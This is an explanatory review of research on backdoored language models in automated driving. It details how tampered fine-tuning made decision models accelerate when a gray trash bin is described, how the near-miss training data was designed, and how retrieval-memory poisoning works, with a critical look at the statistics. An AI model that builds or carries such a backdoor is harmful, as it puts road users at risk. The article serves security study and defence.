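# Physical backdoor triggers in driving systems whose language model decides from text descriptions of the scene

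## Driving from text descriptions, and what a backdoor is

Automated driving systems usually divide their work into perception, prediction and planning. One set of neural networks locates the objects around the vehicle, another forecasts where they will move, and a planner computes a path that avoids them. Since 2023 researchers have also built experimental systems in which a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, decides what the vehicle should do. If the model accepts only text, another component, the scenario descriptor, describes the traffic scene in words. The language model, called the decision model, uses this description to choose a manoeuvre such as slowing down or changing lane.

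Someone who tampers with the decision model during its training can leave a backdoor in it, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. If the trigger is an ordinary object, the attacker only has to put it on the road, without breaking into the vehicle. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried this with a gray trash bin.

Researchers wanted language models in the car mainly for their common sense. *Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pickup truck that crosses a junction with traffic cones in its bed. A human driver recognizes the cones as cargo, but a system that has learned to brake for cones may brake. A hand-written exception for cones on trucks could then fail when the cones are marking off a stretch of road. Many newer systems skip the written description and feed camera images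 into a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes text-only decision-making in simplified simulators as the field's first approach. Work on the text-based design has continued into 2026, though this doesn't show that any production car uses it.

### One scene, from sensors to steering

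A car in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road is closing on a slow truck, and the left lane is free. Cameras and other sensors record the scene, and neural networks turn the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The scenario descriptor then writes down which lane the car is in, what is ahead, how far away it is and how fast it is moving.

The term comes from DiLu, an early system with a typical processing chain. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) breaks each decision into five steps: describe the scene, recall similar past scenes, assemble the prompt, send it to the language model, and decode the answer into an action. The prompt is all the model reads for that decision. In DiLu it contains the scene description, fixed task instructions, the available actions and a few retrieved examples. In their tests on street scenes, Jiao and colleagues also include the car's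 current speed and a route instruction, because an instruction such as "turn left at the junction" can change which manoeuvre is correct.

The decision model writes out some reasoning and then chooses an action. DiLu allows five actions: accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lane left, and change lane right. For the car behind the truck, the model might choose to change to the left lane. A planner turns that choice into a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Vision and Language* (2026) calls this division of labour common and says that safety then depends mainly on the planner.

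Some language models also write the vehicle's path. *GPT-Driver* (2023) turned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a motion planner, and *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. In the 2026 paper's sample scene, the prompt gives the vehicle's speed, its goal of going right, and the coordinates in metres of a car and an adult pedestrian. The pedestrian is a little under seven metres ahead and slightly to the left. The model identifies the pedestrian as the notable object, chooses a right turn at constant speed, and gives six points for the vehicle to pass through over the next three seconds.

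*Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that when models that take in images, reason in language and output a path are actually driving, the path often disagrees with the stated decision. A dangerous decision in the text therefore does not necessarily make the car move dangerously.

After the car moves, the sensors record a slightly different scene and the chain runs again. DiLu ran the chain once per second of simulated driving, but each decision took five to ten seconds to compute, so that version could not have kept up with real traffic.

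### Two kinds of descriptor

The simplest descriptor is a fixed template with slots for measured values. In one test set-up, Jiao and colleagues give the decision model the time to collision for each lane, roughly the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. If the time is 4.8 seconds in the left lane and 7.7 in the right, the model should take the right lane. DiLu's descriptor similarly puts the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles into a standard sentence structure.

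A template can convey only what it has slots for. If its sentences cover only lanes and times in seconds, a roadside trash bin doesn't change the text unless the system counts it as an obstacle, and even then the text leaves out its colour. The format that Afsharrad and colleagues use can describe more, because it gives every detected object a sentence with its class and position, but it still leaves out objects that the detector has no class for.

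Both DiLu and the lane-choice tests of Jiao and colleagues read their numbers directly from the simulator, so no camera had to recognise anything. Good results there are therefore evidence about the decision model but very little evidence about perception.

The other kind of descriptor is a vision-language model that describes the camera image in free-form text. Fu and colleagues used one for their cone example. They gave an image model two photographs of a pickup with cones in its bed, the second of which also showed cones scattered on the ground. They then passed its descriptions to GPT-3.5, which could not process images itself. Given the first description, GPT-3.5 advised that there was no need to slow down. Given the second, it advised slowing down and keeping a distance. The advice differed only because of a few words in the descriptions. A physical trigger would also have to change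 the description to affect the language model's decision.

A free-text description can mention any object, including its colour and position, but it may also leave the object out. Its contents depend partly on what the developers ask for. According to *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the open-source driving system OpenEMMA prompts its vision-language model for traffic lights, other road users and lane markings, a list that does not include bins.

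Several systems fall between the two kinds. *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced Agent-Driver, which has a library of more than 20 functions that turn the output of perception networks into short text messages. One function describes the object directly ahead in the same lane, and another gives the probability that something will occupy a given spot at a given time. The language model decides which functions to call, so an object can go unmentioned if the model never calls a function that would report it. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) continues this design with 27 functions, including a detector that searches the image for any object the model names. If the search finds nothing, the system treats the result as inconclusive.

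### Why developers fine-tune the model and give it a memory

General-purpose language models are mediocre at driving, so developers improve them in two main ways. One is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples from one task and takes far less computing than training a new model. The other is a retrieval database of past scenes and advice, from which the system adds entries similar to the current scene to the prompt.

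Jiao and colleagues measured how fine-tuning and retrieval affected GPT-3.5's accuracy before attacking it. On lane choice in a simple motorway simulator, the untouched model chose correctly in 68.8% of cases and the fine-tuned one in all of them. On descriptions of street scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48% to 72%. Retrieval alone gave smaller gains, to 77.4% in the simulator and 60% on the street scenes. Retrieval could also lower accuracy. LLaMA2, a small open model, fell from 50% to 2% on the street scenes because the longer prompt left it unable to answer in the required format. The street-scene tests used only 50 scenes, so each scene is worth two percentage points and small differences mean little.

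One reason to fine-tune is that a planner has to parse the model's answer. Afsharrad and colleagues consider fine-tuning a prerequisite because a general model would not reliably produce coordinates in the expected layout. They also want smaller models, since the capable ones are too large to run in real time on typical car hardware. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved small models by about ten percentage points at judging whether a car was driving in the style its user had asked for.

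Only some parts of a driving system built on a language model need fine-tuning. When Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the part of Agent-Driver that writes the path, the collision rate fell from 0.79% to 0.21%. For the part that reasons about the scene and picks the manoeuvre, a few worked examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning matters for security because whoever controls it can plant a backdoor in the resulting model.

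The case for a retrieval database is clearest in DiLu, which uses GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. A run counted as complete after 30 decisions without a collision. With no stored scenes to draw on, the system never completed one, and the typical run ended in a crash within five decisions. With 40 stored scenes, the median run lasted at least 25. (Fu and colleagues had earlier reported that GPT-3.5 completed over 60% of runs in the same simulator with no fine-tuning, but their software tools told the model which manoeuvres were safe. DiLu's descriptor leaves out all such judgements of risk.)

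To find similar scenes, DiLu converts the current description into a list of numbers and looks for the stored descriptions whose numbers are closest. The decision model receives the current description along with the past advice retrieved this way. An object mentioned in the description can therefore affect the decision directly or by changing which advice is retrieved.

### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

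*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard definition of a backdoor, written for image classifiers, which has two conditions. First, when the trigger is absent, the tampered model behaves normally, or at least well enough to reach the accuracy its user demands on test data the attacker has never seen. Second, for every input *x* that contains the trigger, the tampered model's output *F′*(*x*) equals *l*(*x*), the answer the attacker has assigned, and *l*(*x*) differs from *F*(*x*), the output of an honestly trained model. In a driving system, the honestly trained model might slow down for an object in the road where the tampered one accelerates.

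Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on a detector of US traffic signs. They altered pictures of stop signs to include a sticker the size of a Post-it note, labeled them "speed limit", and added them to the training data. They tried three sticker designs: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The resulting models classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the altered pictures.

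Some of the damage does not show up in average accuracy. The model with the bomb-sticker backdoor recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean model, so a user who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The only evidence from outside the dataset is a photograph of one real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it, which the model labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

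The tampered model can be thought of as two networks side by side, one that recognizes signs and one that detects the sticker and overrides the first. The user would notice an added network, so the attacker has to train both functions into the same set of weights. Gu and colleagues did find groups of artificial neurons near the end of their sign detector that became active only when a sticker was present.

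They also tested what happens when a user downloads such a model and retrains part of it for a new task, recognizing Swedish signs. The backdoor survived but was weaker. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with stickers, while stickers reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points in a model retrained from an original without the backdoor.

An adversarial patch also appears in the car's view and is easy to confuse with a backdoor trigger. It is a pattern that an attacker computes to exploit the errors of a model trained without tampering. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs in non-malicious software. The computation determines what the patch looks like, whereas someone who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be a plain yellow square.

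The other is a written instruction, such as a command on a roadside board that the descriptor copies into the prompt and the decision model follows. This is a form of prompt injection, which *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by language models, treats as a separate category from backdoors. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists poisoned training data as a training-time attack, and warns that fine-tuning may be susceptible to it and that openly released models leave room for backdoors.

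Replacing the decision model with a copy trained without tampering, while leaving the road unchanged, distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial patch or a written command. The backdoor trigger becomes an ordinary object again, but the patch or command can still work.

### Three measures

Researchers measure a backdoor with three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of trigger scenes in which the model makes the attacker's chosen decision. The false activation rate is the share of scenes without the trigger in which the backdoor activates. Clean accuracy is how often the model decides correctly when no trigger is present.

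A hypothetical test uses 100 scenes to check a model whose backdoor should make it accelerate when a scene contains a gray bin. Twenty scenes contain the gray bin. Another twenty contain a blue bin instead. These are near-miss scenes, which resemble the trigger scene but should not set off the backdoor. The other sixty have no bin.

| Scene | Number | Backdoor fires | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
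| Gray bin | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Blue bin | 20 | 3 | 14 |
| No bin | 60 | 1 | 50 |

The attack success rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Clean accuracy is 64 out of the 80 scenes without a gray bin, or 80%. The false activation rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, across all scenes without the trigger, but 3 out of 20, or 15%, across the blue-bin scenes alone.

Published figures differ in this way. Jiao and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" that covers only near-miss scenes, which they call boundary scenarios. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), a study of a model that sees images directly, instead reports a "false attack rate". Before comparing the two rates, a reader has to check which scenes each one includes.

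The other two numbers have to be compared with an honestly trained model's results. A clean accuracy of 80% would not raise suspicion if the honest model scored 81% on the same scenes, but it would if the honest model scored 95%. And if the honest model also accelerated in 4 of the 20 gray-bin scenes because it drove badly, we could not attribute all 17 of the backdoored model's accelerations to the backdoor.

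## The 2024 experiment that made a trash bin a trigger

Most of the direct evidence on physical triggers for decision models that read text comes from one study, which has two versions. Jiao, Xie and colleagues posted the first, *Exploring Backdoor Attacks against Large Language Model-based Decision Making*, in May 2024. The second, *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The driving results are the same in both, but the assumed attacker is different.

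In the first version, the attacker slips a small share of altered examples into a developer's fine-tuning data. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes the whole model, uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, and hopes developers will choose it because it drives better than a general-purpose model. This attacker can alter as much of the training data as they like, as long as the finished model still performs well.

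The scene-trigger results fit the second attacker better. The training data for the street scenes contained a few dozen simulated bin scenes, some near-miss scenes, and only about fifty ordinary ones. Jiao and colleagues found that altering less than a tenth of the data was enough to plant a backdoor, but they tested this only with trigger words, not with a trigger scene.

### Three objectives

Jiao and colleagues express the attacker's aims as three quantities to minimize. *M*₀ is an honestly fine-tuned decision model, and *M*′ is the tampered one. The prompt contains worked examples *d* and a description *q* of the current scene, and may include the trigger *t*. The attacker wants the response *r*ₐ, which includes the reasoning and the final decision. The loss *L* grows as two responses become less alike, and E is the average over many scenes.

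1. E[*L*(*M*′(*d*, *q*, *t*), *r*ₐ)]. When the trigger is present, the tampered model should give the attacker's response.
2. E[*L*(*M*′(*d*, *q*), *M*₀(*d*, *q*))]. When the trigger is absent, the tampered model should respond as the honest one does.
3. E[*L*(*M*₀(*d*, *q*, *t*), *M*₀(*d*, *q*))]. The trigger should make no difference to an honest model.

The first two are close to the conditions that Gu and colleagues set for image classifiers. The third is an extra requirement, meant to keep the trigger inconspicuous. It suits words better than objects, because a model without the backdoor should ignore an odd phrase at the end of a scene description but slow down when a bin appears in the lane on an otherwise clear road.

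Jiao and colleagues do not report how often a model fine-tuned without the backdoor accelerates when the description mentions a gray bin, which would be the natural baseline for the attack success rate. In their driving tests, they measure this kind of baseline only for trigger words.

### Words, scenes and database entries

The study tests three ways to cause a dangerous decision. All start with a tampered decision model, but they differ in what the attacker must do once the car is on the road.

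In the trigger-word attack, the attacker adds a rare phrase to the prompt while the system is running. The attack worked every time on all three models and both driving datasets, and accuracy on prompts without the phrase stayed within four percentage points of models fine-tuned without the backdoor. Its weakness is that someone who can edit the prompts of a moving car has already broken into it and may have simpler ways to make it crash.

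An attacker who uses a trigger scene needs no such break-in, because the scenario descriptor writes the trigger into the prompt. This route would matter most on a real road, but it was less reliable, with an average success rate of 78.2% across models and datasets.

The last method uses the retrieval database. The attacker stores an entry that describes a particular scene and contains a trigger phrase. When the car encounters a similar scene, the system retrieves the entry and copies it, including the trigger phrase, into the prompt.

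For comparison, Jiao and colleagues ran BadChain, an earlier attack that puts misleading worked examples in the model's prompt instead of tampering with its training. It succeeded in 5.6% to 48.4% of cases against models fine-tuned without tampering. The much higher success rates of the other attacks therefore depend on the tampered training.

### How simulated scenes became training text

To train a model to respond to a bin in the road, an attacker needs many descriptions of such scenes, but ordinary driving datasets contain few. Jiao and colleagues created their scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator that renders camera images. They used a language called Scenic to define one scene, with a gray trash bin in front of the car, and then sampled many variations of it.

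GPT-4, the scenario descriptor, received images from a camera on the simulated car and wrote a description, some reasoning and a decision. The researchers also gave it a randomly chosen speed and route instruction, because without them it tended to answer that the car should slow down or carry on as before. A language model then rewrote the examples meant to carry the backdoor, changing the decision to "accelerate" and adjusting the reasoning to fit. The ordinary training data consisted of descriptions of real street scenes from nuScenes, with sensible decisions.

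The researchers told GPT-4 that a gray bin always stood ahead of the car and instructed it to invent one if it could not detect one. This is a reasonable way to produce consistent training data, but it means a bin in the training text does not prove that GPT-4 recognised one in the picture.

Training on bin scenes alone produced a backdoor that activated far too often. GPT-3.5 accelerated in 94% of the scenes with a gray bin, but also in 96% of the near-miss scenes. This is expected if every training example with the wrong decision has an obstacle right ahead, because any obstacle then predicts acceleration as well as a gray bin does. A car with this model would speed up at almost any obstacle, and its developer would probably notice quickly.

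Jiao and colleagues therefore added near-miss scenes to the training data. They took a bin scene, changed the bin's colour or replaced it with, for example, a mailbox or a football, and kept the sensible decision. They also made the written reasoning follow one pattern in the trigger scenes and another in the near-miss scenes. The ablation, which adds the parts of the design one at a time, shows how much each contributed for GPT-3.5 on the street scenes.

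| Design | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three elements | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Reasoning rewritten by a language model | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| The same, plus near-miss scenes | 18% | 10% | 54% |
| The same, plus separate reasoning patterns | 78% | 12% | 64% |

Near-miss scenes alone nearly removed the backdoor. The model stopped accelerating at blue bins, but it mostly stopped accelerating at gray ones too. It distinguished the two only when the separate reasoning patterns were added, which widened the gap between the acceleration rates at gray and blue bins from 8 to 66 percentage points. Success rose from 18% to 78%, a difference of 30 of the 50 test scenes, so chance is a poor explanation. The clean accuracies differ by at most six scenes, which is too few to support a ranking.

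The ablation suggests that careless or crude tampering would not easily produce such a backdoor, because the version that worked needed carefully matched counterexamples and control over how the model reasons. A model trained this way also writes its check for the bin into its reasoning, which leaves a trace of the backdoor.

### The results for three models

The experiment tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and Google's PaLM2. The lane-choice tests used HighwayEnv, a motorway simulator. In the nuScenes tests, the model chose among five actions, and the attacker wanted it to accelerate.

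| Model | Dataset | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, honestly fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | HighwayEnv | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | nuScenes | 78.0% | 12.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| LLaMA2 | HighwayEnv | 74.2% | 22.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA2 | nuScenes | 86.0% | 16.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| PaLM2 | HighwayEnv | 100.0% | 42.0% | 80.6% | 99.2% |
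| PaLM2 | nuScenes | 36.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Jiao and colleagues write that scene triggers succeeded in more than 65% of cases and in up to 90%. These figures may be averages over the three models, which are 66.7% on nuScenes and 89.8% on HighwayEnv. The individual results range from 36% to 100%, and the abstract doesn't mention that the attack failed in nearly two thirds of the street scenes with PaLM2.

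PaLM2 also had the most extreme results in both directions. On HighwayEnv its backdoor always activated when it should and very often when it should not, but on nuScenes it rarely activated at all. Jiao and colleagues do not explain the difference. A success rate measured on one model and one kind of description is weak evidence about the rate on another.

### How much 50 scenes can show

Each nuScenes test used 50 scenes, so the attack's 78% success rate against GPT-3.5 means it worked in 39 of them. If those scenes were a random sample of all scenes of this kind, the 95% confidence interval would be about 65% to 87% for GPT-3.5, 74% to 93% for LLaMA2 (where the success rate was 86%), and 24% to 50% for PaLM2. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 overlap too much to show which of the two is easier to attack, but PaLM2's is clearly below both.

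The false activation rates are even less certain. GPT-3.5's 12% is six scenes, with an interval from about 6% to 24%. PaLM2's 2% is one scene, which is compatible with a true rate of 10%. These differences matter a great deal for a car that passes thousands of objects a day, but the test is too small to narrow the ranges.

These intervals account only for the random choice of scenes. A second fine-tuning run on the same data could produce a different model with a different backdoor, and for the driving tests Jiao and colleagues report one figure per model, with no measure of spread.

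Even so, the main effect on nuScenes is too large to be noise. GPT-3.5 accelerated in 78% of the gray-bin scenes and 12% of the near-miss scenes, and LLaMA2 in 86% and 16%. The missing baseline doesn't undermine this result. A model without a backdoor might drive badly and sometimes accelerate at a gray bin, but it should do the same at blue bins and mailboxes about as often. Something in the training made both models respond to the gray bin in particular.

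The backdoor reduced clean accuracy much more on HighwayEnv than on the street scenes. On the street scenes, the backdoored models scored four to eight points below models fine-tuned without a backdoor, a difference of two to four scenes that is well within chance. On HighwayEnv, where the task only requires comparing two numbers, GPT-3.5 lost 22 points and PaLM2 nearly 19, so the attack failed its second objective there. Jiao and colleagues correctly stress that the backdoored models still did better than models with no fine-tuning. That would reassure a developer who had only a general-purpose model for comparison, but one who had fine-tuned the same model without a backdoor would wonder why the downloaded copy got a fifth of the easy cases wrong.

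### The unknown trigger on HighwayEnv

Another problem with the HighwayEnv results is that Jiao and colleagues do not state what the trigger scene was. They give the trigger phrase for this simulator and describe the scene they used for the retrieval attack. For the scene-trigger attack, they name only the gray bin, which they describe making in CARLA for the street scenes. The standard HighwayEnv template has no slot for a bin, so someone would have had to add a sentence about it.

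Jiao and colleagues have a public code repository for the study, but in a copy from March 2026, the to-do list still included adding the HighwayEnv dataset and evaluation.

The number of trigger scenes is also unclear. The clean test on HighwayEnv had 124 samples, but the near-miss set must have had a different size, because GPT-3.5's false activation rate was 13.1%, and 16 of 124 scenes would make 12.9% and 17 would make 13.7%. Nobody can calculate a confidence interval without knowing the size of the near-miss set.

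Chance could also explain part of these results. The attack on HighwayEnv succeeds when the model chooses the wrong lane, and there are only two lanes, so a model that responded to the trigger by choosing at random would be wrong half the time. LLaMA2's success rate of 74.2% is less impressive against that 50% baseline, and PaLM2's false activation rate of 42% is close to what guessing would produce. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the near-perfect scores of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 in trigger scenes. Those scores suggest that the models had learned some scene as a trigger, but they are not evidence about bins or any other named object.

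### What the models read in the street-scene tests

Only the nuScenes results involve a trash bin, and the bin was added to text descriptions, not placed on a road. GPT-4 first described images from the dataset, which records real drives. Jiao and colleagues then asked a language model to add a gray bin to those descriptions to make the test scenes. For the near-miss scenes, the model added a bin of another colour or a different object.

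The trigger scene and the original differ almost only in the bin, so a change in the decision is easy to attribute to it. This is a sensible design for testing the decision model alone. But no camera recorded the bin in these test scenes, and no scenario descriptor had to detect it, name it or get its colour right. The 78% is therefore the success rate when the words describing the bin are already in the prompt.

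The wording probably also made the attack easier than it would be on a road. The trigger sentences in the training and test sets use almost the same words for the object. A descriptor on a real car might call it a garbage can or a dark container, and the study does not report how the backdoored models would respond to those words. As tested, the trigger "scene" is close to a trigger phrase, except that its words also appear in ordinary descriptions.

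The bin's position also matters. In the training scenes it was in the middle of the road, directly in front of the car, but the instructions for the test scenes also allowed a bin at the right-hand side of the road. Accelerating past a bin at the kerb may be normal driving, unlike accelerating towards one in the lane, which is dangerous. Jiao and colleagues do not separate the two cases, so an unknown part of the 78% could be harmless decisions.

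According to the appendix, the descriptions for the attack success and false activation tests came from the same block of nuScenes scenes as the ordinary training data. The models had therefore already been fine-tuned on those streets, without the added object and with sensible decisions. The effect on the results is hard to predict. A model that had memorized the original scene might respond less often to the trigger, which would lower the success rate. It might also activate less often at a blue bin, which would make the false activation rate look better than it would on unfamiliar streets. Clean accuracy avoids this problem because it was measured on 50 other scenes.

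The bin scenes in the training data came from a simulator, but the models were tested on descriptions of real streets, which made the test more demanding. The backdoor still worked, so the models had not simply memorised the simulated roads.

A decision counted as correct if it matched the one GPT-4 had chosen for that street scene. Three people checked ten of the 50 scenes in the clean test, and GPT-4's choice matched their majority about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 72% therefore means that the fine-tuned model matched GPT-4 in 36 of the 50 scenes, and GPT-4 may have been wrong in some of those.

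The driving rates also measure written decisions, not collisions. The end-to-end demonstration in the main text of the 2025 version comes from VirtualHome, a simulator of household robots, where the trigger was any task in the kitchen. When a user asked the tampered robot to wash a dish, it put a knife on the bed. The scene-trigger backdoor succeeded in 85% of cases, which shows that the method also works outside driving. But a kitchen is a much broader trigger than a gray bin. Six of the ten standard tasks involved a kitchen, and Jiao and colleagues had to generate separate tasks to see how the robot behaved without the trigger.

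### A poisoned entry in the retrieval database

The retrieval route splits the trigger into two parts. The first is a scene that serves only to make the system retrieve the poisoned entry. The second is a rare phrase in that entry, which activates the backdoor when the decision model processes it. The rest of the entry can describe a plausible scene and give good advice for handling it, so a search of the database for bad driving advice would not find it.

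The attacker can also target a different scene by adding a new database entry, without further training, because the tampered model was trained to respond to a phrase, not a scene. But this route requires more access than the scene trigger. The attacker has to get a tampered model into the car, write to its database, and then arrange or wait for the right scene.

Jiao and colleagues tested the attack with two trigger scenes. On HighwayEnv they used a very specific one, a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, in front of the car. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases with GPT-3.5, 96.8% with LLaMA2 and 95.2% with PaLM2. With the gray trash bin in the street scenes, it succeeded in only 35.5% of cases, but the backdoor activated whenever the system retrieved the poisoned entry.

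The 35.5% is the same for all three models, which makes sense because the retriever chooses the entry before the decision model reads anything. The retriever, a program called Sentence-BERT, matches whole descriptions, so the bin is one detail among many, including the weather, buildings, trees and lane markings. If the current street is wet and lined with shops, the closest match may well be another wet street with shops and no bin.

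Jiao and colleagues used only 31 descriptions of simulated bin scenes, so 35.5% corresponds to 11 of them, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 53%. The database held 25 clean entries and three poisoned ones. A random pick would have hit a poisoned entry about 11% of the time, so the bin did make a match more likely. But a working system might store far more clean scenes, which could make the poisoned ones less likely to be retrieved.

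Jiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a specific scene for reliable retrieval. That is plausible, but besides the scene, their two tests also differed in dataset, database and style of description. The Mazda raises another doubt. The study's pictures of HighwayEnv show all the surrounding vehicles in orange, so whoever wrote the text presumably added the make, colour and hazard lights. On a real road, the attack would depend on a descriptor reporting such details in much the same words each time.

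### Newer models on a related driving task

GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 were all out of date by 2026, and better models may be less easily misled. The closest evidence on this comes from *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several known attacks on language-model agents across four kinds of task. In one task, Agent Drive, an agent makes a series of driving decisions with feedback from its environment, and the attacker tries to cause unsafe behaviour such as a sudden stop.

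Each attack in this study tampers with only one part of the agent. BadChain, the method Jiao and colleagues used for comparison, interferes with the agent's planning. Three attacks poison its memory, which serves as the retrieval database, and two work through its tools or surroundings. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most successful attack of each kind.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Success through planning | Success through memory | Success through tools |
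|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 13.7% | 37.8–53.7% | 17.1–50.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 48.5% | 48.8–95.8% | 10.5–95.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.5% | 57.7% | 77.2–95.3% | 61.9–87.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 43.5% | 75.6–95.2% | 82.9–92.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44.5% | 58.3% | 72.4–92.7% | 85.3–97.4% |

These models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were still vulnerable despite being newer. GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini at the driving task, but three of the six attacks worked more often against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to attack with most methods, but the order of the models changed from one attack to another. One of the tool attacks succeeded in 10.5% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 50.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other succeeded in 95.1% with Gemini and 17.1% with Claude. Attack success against PaLM2 had varied in a similar way between datasets.

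Feng and colleagues' results are more worrying for the retrieval route than those of Jiao and colleagues. In the bin experiment, the poisoned entry was harmful because the decision model had been trained to obey a phrase in it. In their memory attacks, Feng and colleagues changed only the memory, and four of the five models still followed the attacker in most cases under at least two of the three attacks. Most of this is not a backdoor under the definition used for decision models, because replacing the model with a clean copy would not remove the threat. A developer who checks the model's origins but not the database would still be exposed.

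The study adds little about physical triggers. Its triggers enter through plans, memory and tools, and no one placed an object on a simulated road to test whether the agent would describe it and react to it.

An attack could count as successful without spoiling the drive. Feng and colleagues score the same attacked runs twice, once for whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and once for whether it completed the task within the safety constraints. For Gemini 3 Flash under TrojanRAG, one of the memory attacks, these rates are 95.8% and 66.0%. They add up to 161.8%, so at least 61.8% of the runs must have counted as both a successful attack and a successful drive. The agent's accuracy was slightly higher under this attack than without it. A sudden stop on an empty road may break no rule, and the driving task does not measure how many of these stops would have caused a crash.

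## Practical threat or laboratory result: the two views

The 2024 experiment showed that tampered training can make a decision model accelerate when its prompt mentions a gray bin. People who accept that result can still disagree about whether it endangers anyone on a road. Jiao and colleagues present it as a critical security weakness, and *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* takes the same position on models that see images directly. The opposing view is that these are laboratory results and that the hard parts of a real attack have not been done. Nobody seems to have defended that view as a whole in print. Its arguments come from the limits that the researchers themselves state, a survey of attacks on robots, and the way manufacturers build their vehicles.

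### The case for a practical threat

An attacker needs little to set up a trigger scene once the car is on the road. The car's sensors pick up the trigger, so better network security would not stop the attack.

The object also does not reveal the attack. After a crash, investigators would find a bin in the road, where bins sometimes end up by accident. The study of image-reading models uses the example of a football in the street, which children may be following. Because a football can also roll into the street by accident, a backdoor triggered by footballs could cause a crash in any car that runs the model, even with no attacker nearby.

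Developers have a reason to install such a model because it drives better than a general-purpose one. Such a model also takes less work to make than it used to. In the image study, an image-editing model added the trigger object to street photographs, and a language model rewrote the matching answers.

The harm would be physical, because a driving system acts on its own output, whereas a person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot. The image study cites the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. That crash was an operational failure, not an attack, but it shows that a fault in automated driving can be fatal.

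In The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the cybersecurity researcher Alvaro Cardenas describes his field's job as anticipating failures and designing defences "before those weaknesses are exploited". If he is right, the lack of a real attack so far is no reason to delay the research.

### The case for a laboratory result

A full demonstration would place an object on a road and show the car colliding, or at least moving towards a collision. The descriptor would have to mention the object, the model choose the dangerous manoeuvre, and the rest of the vehicle carry it out. For driving, Jiao and colleagues tested only the model's choice.

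The researchers acknowledge that their test sets were small, because no large dataset of text-based driving decisions existed, and say that they ran all their experiments in controlled, simulated environments. A driving simulator could have shown a collision without the danger of a test on a public road.

The image study has a similar gap. It defines the attacker's goal as a written instruction for a dangerous action and treats an accident only as a possible result.

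Sceptics can also object that an attacker who needs "no access to the running car" must still first get a tampered model into it. In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know about the robot. They rate attacks by outsiders who can only talk to the robot as the most practical, and attacks that need complete knowledge of the system as the least practical, because these typically assume a malicious insider or a full leak.

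This ranking supports the sceptics' case less than it first seems to. Someone who uploads a tampered model knows everything about it but may know nothing about the car's controllers or safety filters. Under the survey's definitions, this is partial knowledge, which Huang and colleagues call "a highly realistic and dangerous middle ground".

Finally, an attacker who wants to hurt someone has easier options. A backdoor attack requires training a model, getting a developer to adopt it, waiting until vehicles run it, and finding out which ones do. Putting up a misleading sign requires none of this. The best reply is probably that the two methods suit different attackers, since a backdoor could stay dormant in thousands of vehicles until someone chose to use it.

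### How a tampered model could get into a vehicle

The two views disagree about how a tampered model would get into a car. Neither really disputes that, once it is there, anyone can put a trigger object such as a bin in front of the car.

The 2025 version of the bin study assumes that the attacker uploads the tampered model publicly. Of the three models tested, this is possible only with LLaMA2, because anyone can download its weights, alter them and share the result. Jiao and colleagues tampered with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 through the official fine-tuning services. The resulting models stay on OpenAI's and Google's servers, so the attacker could at most sell access to them.

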